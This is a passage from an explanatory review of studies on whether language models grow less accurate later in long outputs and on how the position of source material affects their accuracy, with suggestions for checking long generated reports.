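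Finally, the later questions may be harder. Another model, o3-mini, wrote the five questions from the Wikipedia article and could easily have started with the most basic fact. Most of the models answered only 30% to 50% of questions correctly when asked one at a time. Accuracy on the first questions in the combined prompts was higher, at 51.3%, although combining the questions generally lowered accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the first questions are easier than average. Ul Islam and colleagues could have checked this, because the models also answered every question alone, but they do not give those results by position.

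The study also found runs of right and wrong answers. After four correct answers in a row, accuracy on the next question was 57%, and after three wrong ones it was 24%. The researchers interpret this as momentum, with errors leading to further errors, but the obscurity of some topics could also explain it. Half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a model that has just made three mistakes is probably answering questions about an obscure topic.

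To see how much this could explain, suppose models answer 60% of questions correctly on half the topics and 20% on the other half, and no answer affects the next.

| Preceding answers in the same response | Accuracy on the next question, SLAQ | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last one wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Last four right | 57% | 60% |
| Last one right | 45% | 50% |
| Last three wrong | 24% | 24% |

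The example nearly reproduces the published figures without assuming that errors cause further errors. They may still do so, but showing this requires an experiment that changes the earlier answers and keeps the topic the same.

Runs of errors help reviewers find more errors, whatever causes the runs. A reviewer who finds three errors in a passage about a little-known company should expect more in the rest of that passage, wherever it falls in the document.

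### Copying a text and replacing words

Using random words avoids the problem that late content may be harder. In a second study, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) gave the word-replacement task to seven models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, most of them small. He matched each output to the correct answer word by word and separated three kinds of error: losing the place in the text, for example by skipping or repeating lines; making the wrong replacement in the right place; and changing a word that no rule covers.

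All seven models lost their place more often and made more wrong replacements later in the output. Three of them, however, made fewer changes to words that no rule covered toward the end. The same output can therefore get better or worse, depending on which errors the reviewer counts.

The models differed widely in how soon they failed. Kutomanov estimated the length at which a model's chance of making a correct replacement falls to 50%. This was 197 words for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 932 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and about 39,000 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini is about 170,000 words, but that is an extrapolation far beyond the lengths tested. Newer models were not always better, since the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which is older than Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, was about 4,500 words.

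The task is more like some real editing jobs, such as changing the terminology throughout a report, than like writing. The model also copies the text from beginning to end, so position in the output corresponds to position in the source. A model that had trouble finding its place in a long source would produce the same results as one that got worse as it wrote.

### Contradictions in long stories

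Stories provide much longer samples of ordinary prose. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 prompts that asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, searched each story for contradictions, such as a character whose eyes are blue in one paragraph and emerald in another.

The number of contradictions grew roughly linearly with story length, as it would at a constant error rate. If the rate rose as the story went on, doubling the length would more than double the count. The average rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was 0.52 contradictions per 10,000 words.

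A constant rate of contradictions is a better result than it seems, because each new statement could contradict any earlier one. A story with 100 statements contains 4,950 pairs, and one with 200 contains 19,900. If every pair were equally likely to conflict, doubling the length would produce about four times as many contradictions. The actual increase may be smaller, since statements far apart may have less to do with each other.

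The straight line is only a rough fit. The correlation between length and number of errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The analysis also compares different stories, and the prompts that lead to long stories may be easier or harder than the rest. For both reasons, the analysis could miss a modest rise in the error rate toward the end.

Li and colleagues also recorded where the contradictions were, and they write that most fall 40% to 60% of the way through the story. Their table of seven error types gives somewhat earlier averages, from 34% to 49% for six types and 12% for sudden changes of narrative perspective. Part of the difference may come from how o4-mini labeled the passages. It marked one passage in each pair as the established fact and the other as the contradiction, but the contradiction sometimes came first. The average position of the later passage,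 worked out from the average distance between the two, was between 40% and 51% for the same six types.

If contradictions were equally likely between any two places in a story, the later of the two passages would be 67% of the way through on average. In the recorded contradictions, it comes well before that point, so there is no sign of a decline in accuracy toward the end. GPT-5 is a partial exception, because its contradictions about dates and times came 91% of the way through on average. But it produced only 0.09 contradictions of any kind per story, so that average is based on a few dozen cases at most.

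These positions include only the contradictions that o4-mini detected. In a separate test, it found 55% of 1,000 planted contradictions, and the paper doesn't report whether it missed more of them late in the story. If it did, the real contradictions come later, on average, than the recorded ones.

### Evidence on recent models

No measurements of accuracy by position appear to have been published for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. The newest results, which include Kutomanov's experiments and the chart study by Goel and colleagues, come from smaller models. In the chart study, precision on scatter plots fell in all five models. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 somewhat older large models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found a limited loss of accuracy as answers grew longer.

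The study closest to the market report, *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), examined research reports with citations, written by models that search the web. As the number of tool calls, such as web searches, rose from 2 to 150, fact-check accuracy fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. These figures cover whole reports, so they don't show whether accuracy fell toward the end. They suggest that the number of sources behind a report may matter more to accuracy than where a claim appears, and that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for a claim.

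Measuring a decline in strong models takes a lot of checking because their error rates are low. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% in the first four fifths of a 600-unit report and 2% in the last fifth. Each report would contain about seven errors, two or three of them in the last fifth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 errors, so they would have to check every unit in 11 reports. They would need more reports if errors cluster.

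The texts in these studies were also much shorter than a 60-page report of around 30,000 words, which limits how far the findings apply to one. The summaries filled about two pages and the SLAQ responses perhaps a paragraph. GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words, or about 18 pages, but the checker looked only for contradictions within each story. It would miss a false market size that a report repeated consistently.

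The table compares the results by task. The effect sizes use different measures, so they show how each curve changes but can't be used to rank the tasks.

| Task and year of study | Models | Shape of the curve | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long summaries, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Level, then a drop in the last fifth | Faithfulness score 0.08 lower in the last fifth than before |
| Long summaries, 2025 | GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 7B | Mostly gradual decline | 0.08 and 0.07 lower |
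| Long summaries, 2025 | Mistral 7B | Nearly level | Less than 0.01 lower |
| Five questions in one prompt, 2025 | 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters | Steady decline | 21 percentage points from first to fifth question, partly because later questions may be harder |
| Biography sections, 2025 | GPT-4o | Level | 0.2 percentage points lower after about 300 more words |
| Replacing words in random text, 2026 | Seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Decline in all seven | 50% accuracy after 197 words for the weakest, tens of thousands for the strongest |
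| Long stories, 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others | Roughly constant rate of contradictions | Later passage 40% to 51% of the way through for six of seven error types |
| Translation of Wikipedia articles, 2026 | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout | Nearly level | Rank correlation with position weaker than 0.05 |
| Points from real scatter plots, 2026 | Five vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna | Decline in all five, with sudden collapses | 10 to 22 percentage points from first to last quarter |

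## Why later text can be less accurate

Accuracy may decline for three main reasons. A model may use up the facts it knows well and turn to ones it barely knows. Its earlier errors may lead to new ones. Or the growing amount of text it has to process at each step may make it less accurate, even if all of that text is correct. The remedy for the market report depends on the cause. If the model had run out of facts it knew well, a shorter report would help. If early errors were the cause, it would help to correct page 8 before the model wrote page 40. If the amount of text were the problem, the model could write each chapter in a new session.

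In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested all three explanations on biographies that GPT-4o wrote from memory, and concluded that the model was running out of facts. But in experiments with sums and long copying tasks, earlier errors had a large effect on later accuracy.

### Where longer biographies lose accuracy

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths, from 100 to 500 words. Factual precision, the share of a text's claims that real-world evidence supports, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

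These figures compare whole texts, but they also give a rough idea of where the extra errors are. Suppose that a long biography starts as accurately as a short one and that every 100 words contain the same number of claims. The error rates are then:

| Part of the biography | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| First 100 words | 5.5% |
| Words 101 to 200 | 10.1% |
| Words 201 to 500 | 10.6% |

Nearly all of the decline comes within the first 200 words. This estimate fits the study's error rates, which were 2.9% in the first sentence, 8.0% in the second, and 9.2% across all sentences after the first. Opening sentences mostly contain basic facts, such as a person's profession and date of birth, which the model rarely gets wrong. The biographies therefore give little reason to expect page 60 of a report to be less accurate than page 2.

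### Planting an error in the first sentence

If errors cause more errors, they should come in runs. To look for runs, Zhao and colleagues marked each claim as 0 if the evidence supported it and 1 if not, then computed the autocorrelation, the correlation between this series and a copy of itself shifted by one or more claims. It was about 0.1 for a shift of one claim and close to zero for larger shifts.

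An autocorrelation of 0.1 sounds negligible, but its effect is easier to judge as a probability. If *e* is the error rate and *r* the autocorrelation between neighboring claims, then:

**chance of an error right after an error = *e* + *r* × (1 − *e*)**

With an error rate of 9%, this gives an 18% chance that the claim after an error is also wrong, compared with 8% after a correct claim. The effect is gone one claim later. The calculation compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so differences between famous and obscure people can't produce the runs of errors, though they could in the SLAQ questions. But neighboring claims often come from the same sentence, and the model may get both wrong because it has little information about that episode.

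The researchers also planted errors. They took opening sentences such as "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942", changed the date to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Factual precision was as follows:

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified opening | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

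The false opening had almost no effect on the rest, which is good evidence that an isolated error doesn't make unrelated claims less accurate. It is weaker evidence about claims that depend on the error, because hardly anything else in an actor's biography depends on the exact date of birth. In the market report, by contrast, growth rates, market shares and forecasts all depend on the market size.

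The study also found little support for the length explanation. Lengthening the "early life" section from about 150 words to about 450 barely changed the accuracy of the career section that followed, which went from 92.5% to 92.8%. The same was true of a section on personal life.

### One topic or two

To test whether GPT-4o runs out of facts, Zhao and colleagues kept each response at about 400 words and changed the number of topics. In one condition, the model wrote one response on a person's early life and another on the person's career. In the other, it wrote two responses that each spent 200 words on each topic, with the order reversed in the second. Both conditions therefore had the same total number of words on each topic, but only the first required 400 words on a single topic in one response.

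Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher with two topics for every pair tested. It rose from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. Length can't explain the difference because it was the same in both conditions.

Extra words can lead to errors. For example, in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he had served as Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly added that he had been promoted to the post in 2009.

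Zhao and colleagues blame exhausted knowledge because it was the only one of the three explanations that had a clear effect in their tests. They acknowledge that they could not directly observe what GPT-4o knew, and that other models may behave differently. The effect was modest, since switching from one topic to two removed only about a sixth of the errors. Most remained even when the model had to write just 200 words on each topic.

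Under this explanation, accuracy falls as the text goes deeper into a topic, which matches position in the document only if the model writes what it knows best first. A report with 20 company profiles returns to well-known facts at the start of each profile, so its errors should cluster at the end of each profile rather than increase across the whole report.

### Editing a model's earlier answers

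It is hard to plant many errors in prose without changing what the correct continuation is. Amit and colleagues avoided this problem with a benchmark called SALT, in which every task has only one correct output and software can mark each unit without a human or AI judge. In some tasks, models multiply matrices, predict what a short program will return, or list all the animals in a passage in order.

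In SALT's tests of more than 50 models, units were less accurate later in the output. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, accuracy on later ones was about 50%. This doesn't prove that the earlier errors caused the later ones, because a hard problem can cause errors throughout. SALT also compares units strictly by position, so a model that skips one unit may get no credit for the correct ones that follow.

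The researchers therefore edited the models' answers, using only the DNA task. In this task, a model rewrites a strand of about 100 letters, replacing each letter with its partner: A with T, C with G, and the reverse. The right answer for each letter doesn't depend on the others, so editing earlier letters in the answer doesn't change what the next one should be. The researchers took a model's own partial answer, added or corrected some errors, and had the model write the next letter again. They then compared this letter with the one the model had written after the unedited answer.

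Adding errors lowered accuracy on the next letter by an average of 23 percentage points, while fixing errors raised it by 12. The share of errors in the whole answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation that errors lead to later errors, though the planted errors were random and real ones may do more or less harm.

Accuracy also fell with length. After adjusting for earlier errors, Amit and colleagues estimated a total drop of 43 percentage points, 95% of which came within about 67 letters. They conclude that length has a limited effect and that earlier errors matter more to whether later units are correct.

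The evidence for a limit is weak. The researchers did not vary length experimentally, and a letter that comes late in the answer also comes late in the source strand. Their statistical model predicts that an AI model that had made no errors so far would get 92% of letters right at the start but only about 23% at the greatest length. Guessing among four letters would get 25% right, so the decline may have leveled off only because accuracy had already reached that level.

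### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used a task in which each answer builds on the last. The prompt lists 100 words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

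A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than on turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. The largest models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect with the same error-free history. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell in the large models too.

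The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context (the text it processes at each step) already contains its own errors. They suggest this happens because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, so size alone would not prevent this.

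Removing older turns from Gemma 3 12B's context made it more accurate, which fits this explanation. Removing them works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total and the new word, but page 50 of a report may depend on a definition from page 3. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals didn't fully solve the problem, partly because the checks took up context space and themselves contained mistakes.

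### When a wrong number is carried forward

Carrying an error forward, as when a report repeats a wrong market size or calculates from it, is different from self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how persistent such errors can be in a ledger experiment. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before.

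The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count, around record 100, by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

Another part of the same task got worse without any planted error. The rate of first errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to about 1.1% in the second, partly because the later records included harder cases, in which the original was 150 or 300 records back. When the original was 5 or 40 records back, the model missed no more duplicates in the second half than in the first. But it also reported more duplicates that weren't there, 39 in 3,740 new records in the second half compared with 1 in 3,860 in the first, perhaps because it had more codes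 to confuse.

Serval also counted only the steps before a run's first error of any kind. Duplicate errors still became more common in the second half, which suggests that some late errors can happen without earlier ones. That result is based on only five late errors on each of the two computers.

### Evidence for an effect of length

The clearest decline in a task with unrelated items comes from a very small model. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 64 separate multiplications in one prompt. Its accuracy fell below 5% on the last problems, even though the model couldn't run out of facts and no answer depended on an earlier one.

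When Cao and Xie cut the model's text every 2,048 tokens and let it continue from the question and a short extract or summary, accuracy stayed above 60% throughout. Using the last 256 tokens as the extract raised the overall score from 47% to 74%. Cao and Xie attribute the decline to length, but cutting the text also removes earlier errors, so their experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of self-conditioning. They also counted unanswered problems as wrong, so some of the late failures may be problems the model never reached.

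In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that accuracy fell as puzzles got longer when a model had to track an exact arrangement through a series of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. If the error rate per move had stayed the same as in the 10-move puzzles, GPT-4o would have solved 47% at 30 moves and 29% at 50. The error rate per move therefore seems to rise, although longer puzzles may also be harder to plan. Guo and colleagues argue that models become worse at retrieving the current arrangement as their own text grows. They limit this theory to tasks that require exact tracking and make no prediction for summaries or other open-ended writing.

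Long contexts may also make models check their work less. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models solved mathematics problems with a long additional input in the context. Researchers then inserted an instruction to check everything again. The models reviewed the same solutions for longer, and gave better final answers, when the additional input was removed.

However, the chart study found no clear loss of precision after up to 200 correct points, and the largest models in the running-total experiment still performed well after 100 correct turns. There is therefore good evidence of an effect of length for small models and for some kinds of exact tracking, but not for ordinary prose by strong models.

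### Whether reasoning prevents the decline

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the running-total experiment, this removed self-conditioning. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy on turn 100 was about the same however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even all of them. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models didn't refer to their earlier answers when reasoning about a new turn. They also think that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern.

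Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single response. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, while large models without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3, could add no more than six.

SALT found that reasoning models were much more accurate overall, but their later accuracy also fell sharply when earlier units were wrong. This part of the study only observed the models' own errors, so some of the pattern may come from hard problems that cause both early and late errors. The timing of the reasoning may explain the rest. In SALT, a model reasons once and then writes the whole answer, whereas in the running-total task it reasons again before each number. A model that thinks for a minute and then writes 60 pages is closer to SALT, while an agent that goes back to the sources before each section is closer to the running-total task.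 No experiment has yet compared the two ways of writing on the same document.

Errors can also occur in the model's reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers planted an error in one step of a correct solution and let the model continue. It still reached the right answer in 72% of cases, either by correcting the error or by ignoring it. But *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems and attributes 89% of them to an early mistake that the model never corrected. The share was 80% for the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B.

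Whether reasoning helps models recover also depends on the task. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks where step-by-step calculation helps, but less often on a test of logical pattern matching.

Errors in their context can still make more recent models less accurate. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro geometry problems along with wrong answers that the models had supposedly given before. Accuracy fell by an average of 37%. Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning, so a limited amount of reasoning was not enough to prevent the drop. However, the models were answering the same question again and could fail by repeating the wrong answer. This closely resembles a report that states the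 same market size several times, but not one that moves on to new facts.

Reasoning can't supply facts that the model never learned. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with similar models that don't reason. On six tests of long factual answers, the reasoning models' precision was on average more than ten percentage points lower. On one measure, precision was 38% for QwQ-32B and 51% for its counterpart, though QwQ-32B also gave more details. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) also finds that letting models reason for longer doesn't reliably make them more factual. Both papers tested 2025 models, and reasoning might still help a model that can search for what it doesn't know.

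### Why the experiments disagree

The most likely reason earlier errors mattered much more in some experiments is that the tasks differ in how much the model uses its previous output. This is an inference, since no study has run the same planted-error test on all of these tasks.

The claims in a biography are nearly independent. To write about an actor's third film, GPT-4o needs information about the film and what it has already covered, but not the actor's date of birth. In a running total, by contrast, every answer starts from the one before. The DNA task falls between these two. Its letters are logically independent, but the model has to keep its place in the strand, and the output is so uniform that a run of wrong letters can become a pattern the model copies. Prose provides more varied cues about what should come next.

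The number of planted errors also differed. Zhao and colleagues falsified one sentence, while the other researchers could make a large share of the history wrong. A biography might well become less accurate as it goes on if every second claim so far is false. Researchers could test this by planting errors in 0%, 10% and 50% of the claims in a long factual text, then comparing new claims that depend on the false ones with new claims that don't.

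### Which documents should get worse

If models run out of facts, accuracy should fall when they write from memory in more detail than they know, as in long profiles of obscure people or companies. Good sources should delay the decline until the sources run out. A fixed length is risky because a model given only enough material for 35 pages but told to write 60 has to repeat itself or invent the rest. Similarly, the chart models placed more points in empty areas after the prompt set a minimum.

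Error propagation should matter most in documents whose later parts use earlier results, such as financial projections, running balances, chronologies and chains of calculations. Long tables in a uniform format are also at risk, even if their rows are unrelated. In these documents, accuracy should fall after the first serious error, wherever it occurs, and stay level if there is none. Repeated edit passes could have a similar effect, because each pass starts from text that may already contain errors.

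If length itself lowers accuracy, the drop should appear even in documents with independent entries and good sources, such as a product catalog. It should depend on how much the model has written in the current session and be largest in small models. If the 300th entry is less accurate than the 30th, even though it is no harder and no earlier entry is wrong, length is the most likely cause.

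## How the position of source material affects the output

The 300th entry in a product catalog may also be wrong because its facts come from a part of the source files that the model uses poorly. This effect depends on where the evidence is in the input, not on where the sentence is in the output, but people often cite research on it as evidence that accuracy falls toward the end of long outputs.

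### The "lost in the middle" finding

The best-known research on inputs comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages with each one. One passage contained the answer, and the others covered related subjects. The researchers then moved the passage with the answer to different positions. With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, the models answered the following shares of questions correctly:

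| Position of the answer | 1st passage | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was 22 percentage points less accurate when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it was in the first. With the answer in the tenth passage, it did slightly worse than with no passages, when it answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory.

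GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed a lopsided version of what became known as the U-shaped curve. Most of the loss had occurred by the fifth position, and accuracy recovered less than half of it by the last. For Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, accuracy differed by less than five points between the best and worst positions.

The questions needed only short answers, so the experiment provides no evidence about position in the output.

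### Why models favor the beginning and the end

Most language models use causal attention, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The first words of the input are therefore available to every later token, and the last words to very few. Because the model processes the text in many layers, early words also influence later ones indirectly, through the words in between. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, in a simplified network, the advantage of early words grows with every layer.

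Position encodings, which represent how far apart two tokens are, have the opposite effect. Many of them weaken attention between distant tokens, which favors the end of the input because it is closest to where the model starts writing. Training probably strengthens this effect, because the next word in ordinary text depends mostly on the words just before it. Text in the middle of the input has neither this advantage nor the one that text at the beginning has.

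Dream-7B, a model without causal attention, fits this explanation. It is a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once and lets each token draw on text before and after it. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) reports that with inputs of 8,000 tokens or more, Dream-7B favored text close to the answer but not text at the beginning.

Researchers disagree about whether models' weakness at using information in the middle of their input is permanent. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calls it a "structural inevitability" of deep models with causal attention, and finds that it worsened during the first 100 steps of training. But *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes it to training that rarely requires information from the middle. Training Mistral 7B on questions about short segments of long texts greatly reduced the weakness. Models may therefore start with this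 weakness and still learn to use information in the middle.

### Results for newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test with newer models and different questions. In English, the gap between the best and worst of five positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model. Even a model that used every position equally well would almost always show some gap by chance, and with 500 questions, 2.1 points is only about ten answers. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

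The position that models handle worst can also change with the length of the input. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with text near the end. In long inputs, they often used the middle better than the beginning.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested still longer inputs. They inserted a paragraph of invented facts into shortened versions of Balzac's novels and asked models 30 questions about each version. They varied the paragraph's position and the length of the text, up to each model's limit, which ranged from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found nearly all the stated facts at every position. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to about 80% when the paragraph was exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate when the paragraph was in the middle than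 when it was near either end, and on questions that required an inference, its accuracy in the middle was close to 50%.

In a second test, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through the text. GPT-5 mini answered all ten questions correctly when the facts were mostly near the beginning and end, and none when they were mostly near the center. The researchers treat this difference as statistically significant, but they ran only one quiz per arrangement and prompt, so a single failed response could account for all ten errors.

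*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger drops, but it moved the question instead of the evidence. It placed a school math problem in the middle or at the end of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of other text, using 50 problems per condition. The table shows how many points accuracy changed at about 64,000 tokens when the problem was in the middle instead of at the end.

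| Model | Surrounded by other unanswered questions | Surrounded by unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −94 | +2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −88 | −32 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −48 | −14 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −36 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −22 | −2 |

Four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, lost 18 to 54 points when the problem was placed among unanswered questions. The researchers tested unrelated prose only on the first five models, and three of those hardly changed. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from confusion about which question to answer. When the surrounding text contained other math problems, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the others, compared with 22% for problems at the end.

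For the market report, these results matter more for instructions than for sources. A model may overlook a request in the middle of a long prompt if similar requests surround it, but repeating the request at the end should help. When Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the problem at the end, all nine models scored within four points of their usual accuracy at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models they tested this way still scored 10 to 12 points below their usual accuracy.

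### Summaries and the middle of the source

A summary has to use the whole source, so a model that can find a single fact in the middle can still misreport that part. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) examined summaries of research papers, news articles and other sources by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Most summaries were about 200 words long. For each summary sentence, software found the source document or section that best supported it and scored how strong that support was.

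In several of the six collections of sources, summary sentences about the middle of the source material were less faithful than those about the beginning or end. One exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did better on the middle when given 100 documents per summary, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus did worse.

The middle of a research paper may simply be harder to summarize than its introduction and conclusion. To test the effect of position more directly, Wan and colleagues put the most important documents or sections first, in the middle or last, and had GPT-4o summarize each version. The faithfulness scores, out of 100, were:

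| Source | Most important first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News articles (MultiNews) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Research abstracts (MultiXScience) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| 100 documents (SummHay) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Placing the important documents in the middle gave the worst results in only two of the five collections, and in one of those the difference was small. The largest effect was in the longest sources, where GPT-4o did far better with the important documents at the end. These results show that order can matter a lot, but they are weaker evidence for a general "lost in the middle" effect than the U-shaped curves suggest.

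GPT-4o's summaries became less faithful when it summarized each document separately and then merged the results. A similar method had reduced the drop in faithfulness at the end of Llama's summaries, so a method that reduces that drop may not reduce the effects of source position.

### A 90-page source summarized in order

Suppose a model summarizes a 90-page industry study in 15 pages, following the order of the study and giving each part equal space. Its usual error rate is 2%, but something raises it to 6% in one third of the summary. The location of the errors then depends on the cause:

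| Cause | Summary pages 1–5 (source pages 1–30) | Summary pages 6–10 (source pages 31–60) | Summary pages 11–15 (source pages 61–90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak use of the middle of the source | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Positional decline | 2% | 2% | 6% |

Real summaries rarely cover the source so evenly. If the model uses ten pages for the first 30 pages of the study, it has only five left for the other 60. Source pages 31 to 60 might fill summary pages 11 to 13. Errors from the middle of the source would then appear near the end of the summary and look like positional decline.

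The checker therefore has to record each unit's position in the summary, the source page it came from and whether it is correct. If nothing in the source supports a unit, the checker should write "no source" instead of assigning the closest page. Otherwise, invented claims will count as errors from a part of the source that the model may not have used.

With these records, the checker can compare units that come from the same part of the source but appear early or late in the summary. A summary that follows the source's order has few such units, so it helps to produce a second summary in a different order, as in the chart tests. If the second summary covers pages 31 to 60 first, errors caused by the model's weak use of the middle of the source would move to the front, while errors caused by accuracy falling late in the output would stay at the end.

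One summary is usually too short to show whether error rates differ between its thirds. At ten units a page, each third of a 15-page summary has 50 units, so the expected number of errors is one at a 2% error rate and three at 6%. A checker would need about 370 units from each third, or roughly eight summaries, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Finding what the summary left out

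Checking all 150 units of the summary still can't reveal an omission, because a missing fact isn't among them. Suppose page 10 of the study reports that a company's sales grew by 12%, and page 47 explains that most of the growth came from buying a competitor. A summary that gives only the first fact passes a check against page 10 but misleads the reader.

Omissions may also depend on where material appears in the source. *ARC* (2025) found that models' summaries of long Canadian legal cases drew more on the beginning and end than on the middle, while human-written summaries showed no fixed pattern. In a second collection, the human summaries were closer to the models' pattern, so some of the imbalance there may reflect where the important material was. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) also found that which passages models extracted as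 evidence depended on their location in the source, whereas most of the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole source.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries of product reviews and news material were only slightly more similar to the beginning of the source than to the middle or end, which scored almost the same.

Telling a model not to invent anything can make it omit more. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili gave GPT-5 mini the longest text it could process, it found 89% of the stated facts under an ordinary prompt. It found only 72% when the prompt also told it not to make anything up and to answer "not mentioned" if the text lacked the information. The same instruction reduced invented answers, so someone who checked only the output would see the improvement but not the omissions.

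To find omissions, the checker has to sample the source. Before reading the summary, the checker lists important facts from each part of the study, then looks for each one in the summary. The results might be:

| Source pages | Important facts listed | Reported correctly | Reported wrongly | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| 31–60 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
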